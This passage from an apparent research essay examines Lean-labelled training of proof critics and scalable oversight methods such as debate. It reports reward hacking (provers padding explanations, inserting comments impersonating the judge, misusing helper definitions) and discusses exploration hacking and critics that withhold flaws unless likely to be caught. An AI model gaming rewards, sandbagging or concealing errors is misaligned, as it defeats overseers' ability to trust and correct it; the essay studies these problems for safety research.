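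DeDeo and Duede therefore distinguish a thin reading of the standard view from a thick one. On the thin reading, any derivation of the theorem is enough, which validates the theorem but not the particular proof. On the thick reading, the derivation must also follow the steps of the prose. The criticism of step 4 then has a formal counterpart, namely that no derivation follows the step as written. But deciding whether a derivation follows a text requires evidence and judgement, and a kernel cannot check this.

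Tanswell (2015), in *A problem with the dependence of informal proofs on formal proofs*, objects that each prose proof has too many formal versions. Some may be correct and others not, so somebody has to explain which ones count. Step 4, for example, fails in one version and passes in two. In a labelling pipeline, a criticism can therefore gain or lose its formal counterpart when the translator changes. Hamami replies that the versions that count are those produced by a routine translation, which expands each step using only rules that readers learned in their training. A pipeline could apply this criterion by fixing the permitted rules before it processes any proofs.

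Weatherall and Wolfson describe Yehuda Rav's 1999 thought experiment about an oracle that could tell whether any mathematical statement was true. Rav thought the oracle would doom mathematics, because people develop new methods and concepts by searching for proofs. Formalizing a proof also separates it from the objects it is about. Larvor (2012), in *How to think about informal proofs*, similarly holds that prose arguments depend on their content as well as their logical form. If Rav and Larvor are right, a critic trained only on formal verdicts would miss much of what a mathematician looks for in a proof, and Lean's acceptance of a proof would be no evidence against an objection to its method. Weatherall and Wolfson go further and argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to be valuable.

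Annotators can label criticisms without first settling this dispute. Hamami points out that the account of how readers check steps and fill gaps does not mention formal proof, so opponents of the standard view can accept it too. When a step is true but unsupported, annotators can use this account to ask whether the intended reader could fill the gap in a reasonable time. The philosophical views differ more over complaints about method and insight, which a pipeline can exclude from its correctness labels.

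### A better critic with a lower score

Suppose a training set has 100 sound proofs and 100 flawed ones. Suppose also that Lean misses the fault in 30 of the flawed proofs, such as an irrelevant reason given for a true claim, so the pipeline labels those 30 sound. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured the real share. LeanPRM's reward is 1 for getting every label right and 0 for objecting to a proof labelled sound. Assume that none of the critics below objects to a sound proof, and that each gives the exact location of every error it finds.

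| Critic | Average reward on the 100 flawed proofs | Average reward on all 200 | Proofs truly judged right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds all 100 flaws | 0.70 | 0.85 | 100% |
| Finds only the 70 that Lean catches | 1.00 | 1.00 | 85% |
| Finds none | 0.30 | 0.65 | 50% |

Training favours the second critic over the first. A test set from the same pipeline would hide this problem, because the second critic would get a perfect score on it.

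Unlike silent repair, this bias remains even if every translation is faithful. As with sound steps that Lean rejects, the harm depends on whether the critic can predict which labels are wrong. If it reacts to all 100 flaws in the same way, the labels mark its objections as correct 70% of the time, so it will keep objecting. The better a critic is at recognizing types of error, the more easily it can learn that objections to unsupported claims are never rewarded and stop making them, while still reporting false claims.

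LeanPRM's labels for missing reasons are probably wrong in both directions. LeanPRM labels some sound steps as unjustified assumptions, as the audit found, and it labels a step as correct if automation proves it, even if no reader could follow it.

### Masking, human labels and a separate verdict

A pipeline can mask doubtful proofs, meaning that it leaves them out of the reward. It can pay people to correct some labels. Or it can let the critic mark an objection as uncheckable and excuse it from the penalty. In the invented example, the average rewards become:

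| Remedy | Critic that finds all 100 | Critic that finds 70 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Mask 20 of the 30 mislabelled proofs | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Mask all 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| People correct 6 of the 30 labels | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| People correct 20 of the 30 labels | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| No penalty for objections marked uncheckable | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Masking the proofs that Lean has mislabelled can at best make the two critics score equally. It stops training from penalizing the better critic but doesn't reward it for finding the 30 flaws. The pipeline must also be able to recognize these proofs. A model could look for steps whose stated reason Lean never used, though it would also flag many harmless ones.

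Human labels are the only remedy in the table that can put the better critic ahead, but only after people correct more than half of the 30 wrong labels. The pipeline labels 130 proofs sound, so annotators reading at random would have to check about 70 to find 16 of the mislabelled ones. They would read fewer proofs if they started with those that Lean passes and a prose critic rejects. If that critic flagged 24 of the 30 along with 20 sound proofs, people could correct 24 labels by reading 44 proofs. A random sample of 44 would contain about ten of the mislabelled proofs. The annotators would also need a written rule about which gaps count and for which reader, or they may disagree as often as ProcessBench's did.

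Letting the critic mark objections as uncheckable preserves criticisms that training would otherwise suppress, but it is easy to abuse. If such objections cost nothing, a critic can attach one to every proof. Paying for them without checking would be worse. A pipeline could instead have people check a random share q of them, with a reward of +1 for each objection they confirm and −1 for each they reject. If an objection has a probability p of being right, its expected reward is

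q × p − q × (1 − p) = q(2p − 1)

This is positive only if p is above one half, so objecting benefits the critic only when it is more likely right than wrong. Checking fewer objections saves money and weakens the incentive, but doesn't change that threshold.

This arrangement works best if the critic gives separate verdicts on whether each step's claim is true in its context and whether the proof gives the intended reader enough reason to believe it. Lean can supply many labels for the first verdict, and people can supply fewer for the second. Testers could then score the same critic both ways, counting every unsupported step as an error for LeanPRM and only those that affect validity for ProcessBench.

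## What can this method add to the supervision of AI that people cannot check?

Proof assistants could supply training labels for proofs that people cannot grade, provide hidden answers for testing other methods of oversight, and reduce how much people have to read. Only the first use requires a critic trained on formal verdicts.

### Labels for harder proofs

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues argue that the difficulty of LeanPRM's data depends on the prover, not on the supply of expert annotators. If later models write longer and harder proofs, the same pipeline can label those proofs and train a stronger critic on them.

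This works only if the rest of the pipeline improves along with the prover. LeanPRM takes its theorems from existing collections, and a stronger prover will solve more of them, leaving fewer mistakes to label. The pipeline will therefore need harder theorems stated in Lean, and the team lists generating them as future work. The model that compares the prose with the code will also have to judge harder material, and fewer people will be able to check its judgements. But a prover that writes better Lean should have fewer sound steps rejected for formal reasons.

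### When a prover trains against the critic

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also suggest using their critics as rewards for training provers, but they have not tried this. A prover trained this way could learn to write proofs that the critic accepts even when they are wrong.

Suppose a prover writes eight wrong proofs of a theorem that is too hard for it, and the critic accepts one. Under group relative policy optimization, the accepted proof gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38. If the critic had rejected all eight, every advantage would have been zero. On problems beyond its ability, the prover therefore learns only from the critic's mistakes. More attempts make a mistake more likely. If a critic has an independent 5% chance of missing each flawed proof, it will accept at least one of 64 flawed proofs about 96% of the time.

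The closest experiment is in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (Milikic, Bamas and colleagues, 2026). Its critics read Lean code, not prose, and predict whether Lean will accept it. The aim is to save time, since Lean took about 420 seconds to check each batch of 1,024 proofs. While a critic judged a batch, Lean checked as many of the proofs as it could, which was about 43% with the best critic. Lean's verdict was the reward for those proofs, and the critic's prediction was the reward for most of the rest. The team later ran Lean on all the proofs from three training steps to count the critic's mistakes.

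The best critic combines two models and accepts a proof only if both do. The other two critics are single classifiers. The last column gives the prover's first-attempt success rate on miniF2F competition problems after about 170 steps.

| Critic | Invalid proofs accepted, step 25 | Step 125 | Step 250 | Prover's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models that must agree | 17.8% | 25.7% | 28.9% | 62.2% |
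| Classifier with 8 billion parameters | 37.0% | 56.9% | 74.1% | 57.6% |
| Classifier with 395 million parameters | 87.6% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 48.4% |

Training on Lean's verdicts alone raised the prover from 53.8% to 62.4%. The prover did almost as well when trained with the best critic, but it got worse when trained with the weakest, even though Lean still supplied about a third of the rewards. The weakest critic's accuracy implies that at least half of the training proofs in that run were valid at step 25, but only about a third were valid at step 250.

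The error rates may have risen because the prover exploited the critics, or because its remaining mistakes became subtler as it improved and so would fool any critic more often. To separate the two effects, the team could test each critic on the mistakes of an equally good prover trained only on Lean. Exploitation is the more likely explanation for the weakest critic, because its prover was getting worse.

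A critic of prose would usually have no Lean verdicts to correct it during training. In the nearest comparison, Milikic and colleagues used the best critic's predictions instead of Lean verdicts for every proof. The prover trained this way reached 59.0%, 3.2 points lower than with some Lean verdicts but well above its starting point. An imperfect critic can therefore improve a prover over one pass through the training problems, but the experiment doesn't show what happens in longer training without Lean.

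### Which mistakes a prover can exploit

The kind of mistake a verifier makes matters as well as the number. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues studied this (*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, 2026) with access-control rules, which allow or block a request according to ten facts about it. A program can calculate exactly which facts each decision depends on. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain the decisions, using deliberately flawed verifiers as rewards, and recorded each explanation's true score.

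One verifier checked that the cited facts were enough to settle the decision but did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts when three were enough. The verifier's score reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.871. Random mistakes by the verifier weakened the training signal but did not teach the model a comparable trick. The verifier that allowed padding did harm in all ten replication runs, but the amount varied.

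Silent repairs may be more dangerous than random labelling errors when a critic is used as a reward, because a prover can learn to produce whatever kind of flaw the repairs have trained the critic to accept. Arunkumar and colleagues found that, for a given amount of error, excessive leniency did more damage than excessive strictness, but they also cite an experiment on grade-school mathematics in which false rejections did more harm. Their own setting is far from mathematical proof, so the comparison is only suggestive.

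Proofs can contain padding too. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of automated grading for university mathematics, a model was asked to prove properties of minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points of a network with the smallest total edge weight. It instead submitted an argument about the difficulty of an invented problem called "12Partition". Human experts gave such irrelevant proofs zero, but model graders routinely gave partial credit because the mathematics itself was sound. A critic that labels steps one at a time can make the same mistake, because every step of an irrelevant proof can be correct, so it must also check that the last step establishes the theorem.

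A better critic reduces the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained against a weak verifier peaked at step 200, while one trained against a stronger verifier was still improving at the end. Even so, a panel of reference models unanimously rejected some of the work that the stronger verifier had newly credited. *QED-Nano* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for prose proofs, in which a small prover trained against a model grader improved on two proof benchmarks as its training reward rose. This is evidence against rapid exploitation of the grader, though the benchmark graders would miss some exploitation if they shared the training grader's blind spots.

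Replacing the critic with Lean removes some loopholes but not all. During the training of *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), which writes Lean, the pass rate jumped around step 80 because the prover had learned to misuse its ability to add its own commands and helper definitions. The developers repaired the reward and resumed training from step 80, which suppressed the cheating. They could close this loophole with explicit rules. A learned critic has no such rules, so fixing it would require new examples and more training.

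LeanPRM's pipeline could supply those examples by labelling the prover's latest proofs at intervals. Unlike the labels that DeepSeek's method refreshes, these labels would not depend only on models' judgement. Milikic and colleagues kept the critics fixed throughout training in their experiment, so the benefit of refreshing them is untested. A pipeline should also choose some proofs at random for checking, because otherwise Lean may mostly check those that compile quickly.

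### Debate with the answer hidden

Mathematics can also help researchers test methods of oversight that don't use Lean. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue before a less capable judge, and training rewards whichever one convinces the judge. The hope is that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend. One known weakness is the obfuscated argument. According to the UK's AI Security Institute, a dishonest debater can quickly construct one that an honest debater would need exponentially more time to refute.

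To test debate, researchers need questions whose answers they know but the judge does not. They can then measure how often the judge is right, and whether that changes as the debaters learn to persuade. Mathematics offers such questions at almost any level of difficulty.

UK AISI runs the Alignment Project, which, together with its partners, has £27 million available for research. The fund chose its first 60 projects from more than 800 applications, and one of its grants supported two of LeanPRM's researchers. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* invites experiments on newer debate protocols and on whether small changes in the input alter their results. It also invites settings that reproduce the scalable oversight problem with small models, which would make experiments cheaper. A companion list, UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, poses theoretical questions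 about prover-estimator debate, a protocol designed to avoid obfuscated arguments.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind ran an experiment of this kind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style problems, with a weaker model, Flash Lite, as the judge. They used the right answers only for scoring, not for training. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and received a reward if the judge accepted it. In debate, the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

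The baseline's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed high. Peak accuracy with debate was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the right answers.

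Debate worked only after the team restrained the critic. Without a word limit, the critic soon won almost every debate because the judge favoured long criticisms. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. With a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. In that case, letting the first player reply brought accuracy close to that of an ordinary debate with the stronger judge.

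Criticism can also help without any training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used programming and logic problems with checkable answers. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five model pairings, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just repeating them. It is plausible that critics help when these two conditions hold, but five pairings are too few to establish it.

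If the rule holds, LeanPRM's small critic would add little to the judgement of a leading commercial model, which is already more accurate on hard proofs. The critic might help a weaker judge or a non-specialist.

None of these experiments uses a proof assistant. Kenton and colleagues scored only the final answer, so a solution that reached the right number by bad reasoning counted as correct. They point out that this also makes the judge's job harder, because after finding a flaw in the reasoning, the judge still has to work out whether the answer is right anyway.

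Lean could check the reasoning itself, with the result hidden from a judge. The judge would read a prose proof and a critic's objection, and the researchers would compare its decision with Lean's result. Many of the steps that LeanPRM labels incorrect are probably sound, so a better test would use steps that Lean has refuted, in translations that people have approved.

### Tiny agents on graphs of theorems

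A technique called synthetic scalable oversight also removes the language models. It replaces mathematics with a randomly generated graph, in which each point stands for a theorem or its negation and the links show how much proving one would help prove another. The program fixes which theorems are true and hides this from the agents. Each agent sees a few theorems at a time and can try to prove one, propose a new one, or estimate whether one is true. The graph determines whether an attempt succeeds, so nobody has to write or check a real proof.

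The agents are neural networks with fewer than 10,000 parameters in total, and dozens of training runs take minutes on eight graphics processors. The developers used this speed to compare ways of rewarding cooperation. They tried a shared reward for proving target theorems, a prediction market and a reward for any proof. An automated search through about 4,000 other reward rules found one that led the agents to settle targets more efficiently than any of those three did.

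That result concerns cooperation in proving theorems, not whether a judge can recognize the truth. The developers propose a version for debate but report no results from it. In that version, the graph records how the judge thinks claims bear on one another, and the debaters choose which claims to reveal. The answer that counts as correct is the one the judge would reach after seeing every claim, even if the judge's beliefs are false. This version can therefore reveal debates that hide relevant arguments, but not those that exploit the judge's errors.

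The developers also acknowledge that realistic graphs are hard to make. Mathlib, for example, leaves out the useless theorems and duplicate proofs that real researchers come across. The test they consider most important is whether their agents rank debate protocols in the same order as experiments with language models do. Until they have run it, the method is a way to generate hypotheses about oversight that uses few resources.

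### Less for people to read

In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) argues for a third, more direct use of formal proof, in which people check the statement of a theorem and leave its proof to the machine. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state and hundreds of pages to prove. If Lean accepts a formal proof, a person needs to confirm only that the Lean statement expresses the theorem. Miranda warns that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof.

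In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) measured how much reading this would save for the ten results that OpenAI published with Lean proofs in August 2026. The proofs take up 20.6 megabytes and the statements 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1.

The twelve statement files are still hard to read. They contain 38 theorem statements and 218 definitions written for the project rather than taken from Mathlib, and a reader has to compare each of these definitions with its standard meaning. The fourth result, a claimed counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, has a 223-line statement with 22 such definitions. The conjecture concerns von Neumann algebras, a specialized area of analysis. Kallel and El Louadi conclude that checking the statement would take days of work by a specialist in that area who also reads Lean fluently, and very few such people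 exist.

For example, one definition describes a property of a group by its actions on a certain class of spaces, and Lean's type system restricts that class. The restriction may be harmless, but someone who knows the subject has to decide whether it is.

A critique of the result appeared within a day, and the dispute was still unresolved four weeks later. According to the critique, the groups in the construction fail a condition that the conjecture requires. But Kallel and El Louadi report that the Lean statement includes this condition and defines it in the standard way. If they are right, the kernel has already checked that the groups in the formal proof satisfy it, so the objection could apply only to the prose, unless the check was faulty. This part of the dispute was therefore easier to settle than four weeks of disagreement suggests, but a specialist still had to check the other definitions.

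The shortage of readers gets worse as proofs become cheaper. OpenAI reported computing costs of less than $2,000 per problem. Suppose a laboratory spends $100,000 a month at that price and produces 50 results in one field. If the field's specialists can spare 100 hours a month and each statement takes 25 hours to check, they can check four of the 50. Using Mathlib's definitions where possible would reduce the work per statement, because other mathematicians have already examined those definitions.

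Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine can take over this work completely. To compare a statement with the intended question mechanically, someone must first formalize the question, and that formalization needs checking too. Their argument rules out a formal guarantee, but fallible help is still possible. Models trained to compare statements with prose already catch many mistranslations, and they could direct a specialist to the most doubtful definitions. Checking statements this way is a different job from criticizing a proof. Once a theorem has a faithful statement and a sound formal proof, nobody needs a prose critic to establish that it is true.

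### Questions that have no formal statement

The main objection to all three uses is that the most important questions about AI safety are not theorems. A supervisor may want to know whether a model is concealing its intentions or whether a proposed research programme is worth pursuing. Lean can't label answers to either question as right or wrong, so the uses depend on whether skills and findings from mathematics transfer to such questions.

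Mathematics may be a misleadingly easy case. UK AISI warns that tasks people can easily oversee may be unusually well suited to alignment methods, and so may hide how those methods fail. The same could be true of tasks that a machine can check. A proof consists of explicit steps, any one of which is a definite fault if false, whereas the case for a research plan usually depends on many uncertain judgements, none of them decisive alone. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but wrong arguments to be harder for a judge to detect in areas that depend on such judgements.

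Miranda replies that most of what people care about, including love, can in principle be expressed mathematically. Even if he is right, people would still have to judge the definitions. Someone could define "the model intends to deceive" as a condition on the model's internal activity and prove that a particular model doesn't meet it. People would then have to decide whether the definition captures deception, which is at least as hard as checking the definitions in the Connes statement. Miranda himself suspects that knowing what people want may be impossible to delegate.

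A more modest reply is that a critic needs to transfer a skill, such as noticing that a conclusion doesn't follow. There is some evidence for this. FoVer's training on formal logic and arithmetic improved one small model's judgement of everyday reasoning, though stronger models gained less. Research plans also contain mathematical parts, such as a statistical calculation or a claim about how an algorithm scales. A critic that reliably found errors in those parts would leave people more time for the rest.

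A critic might see a flaw in an argument and not report it. UK AISI describes exploration hacking, in which a model withholds its best answers during training so that training will not reinforce them. In mathematics, a formal label can show that a critic failed to report an error, and training can penalize the omission. But a model that can tell a mathematics problem from a safety question could learn to report flaws honestly only where a checker might catch it withholding them. High accuracy on proofs would then be weak evidence of its honesty elsewhere.

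### What evidence would decide it

Researchers can test transfer wherever they know an answer that the critic does not, even if the answer has no formal statement. For example, experts could plant errors in research plans and reports, and researchers could compare how well three copies of one model find them: one without further training, one trained on proofs with Lean's labels, and one trained on the same proofs with another model's labels. If the copy trained on Lean's labels found more errors than the other two at the same rate of false alarms, formal labels would have improved its judgement outside mathematics. If both trained copies improved equally, the benefit would come from practice in judging proofs and not from Lean.

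The researchers should then train a writer against each critic and have experts grade the plans the critic accepts, because testing the critics on planted errors cannot show which weaknesses a writer would learn to exploit.

To test whether mathematics is a good place to compare oversight methods, researchers would need to run the same methods (a judge alone, a judge with a critic, and a debate with replies) on proofs and on several other subjects with hidden answers. If the methods ranked similarly each time, results from mathematics would be a useful guide. Existing results give reason for caution. A reply from the first player helped the weakened judge in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, but Elasky and colleagues found no measurable benefit from replies in programming and logic. Only Kenton's team trained its debaters, so the subject may not explain the difference.

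Researchers can test whether a critic detects a model's intentions by planting an intention themselves, so that they know the right answer. UK AISI suggests having one team train a model to pursue a harmful goal while another team, which doesn't know how the first did it, applies an alignment method. The researchers then measure how much of the harmful behaviour remains. The same setup could show whether a critic trained on proofs notices signs of the goal in the model's written arguments more often than an untrained critic. A planted goal may be easier to find than one that arises by accident, so a critic's success on this test would be weaker evidence than its failure.
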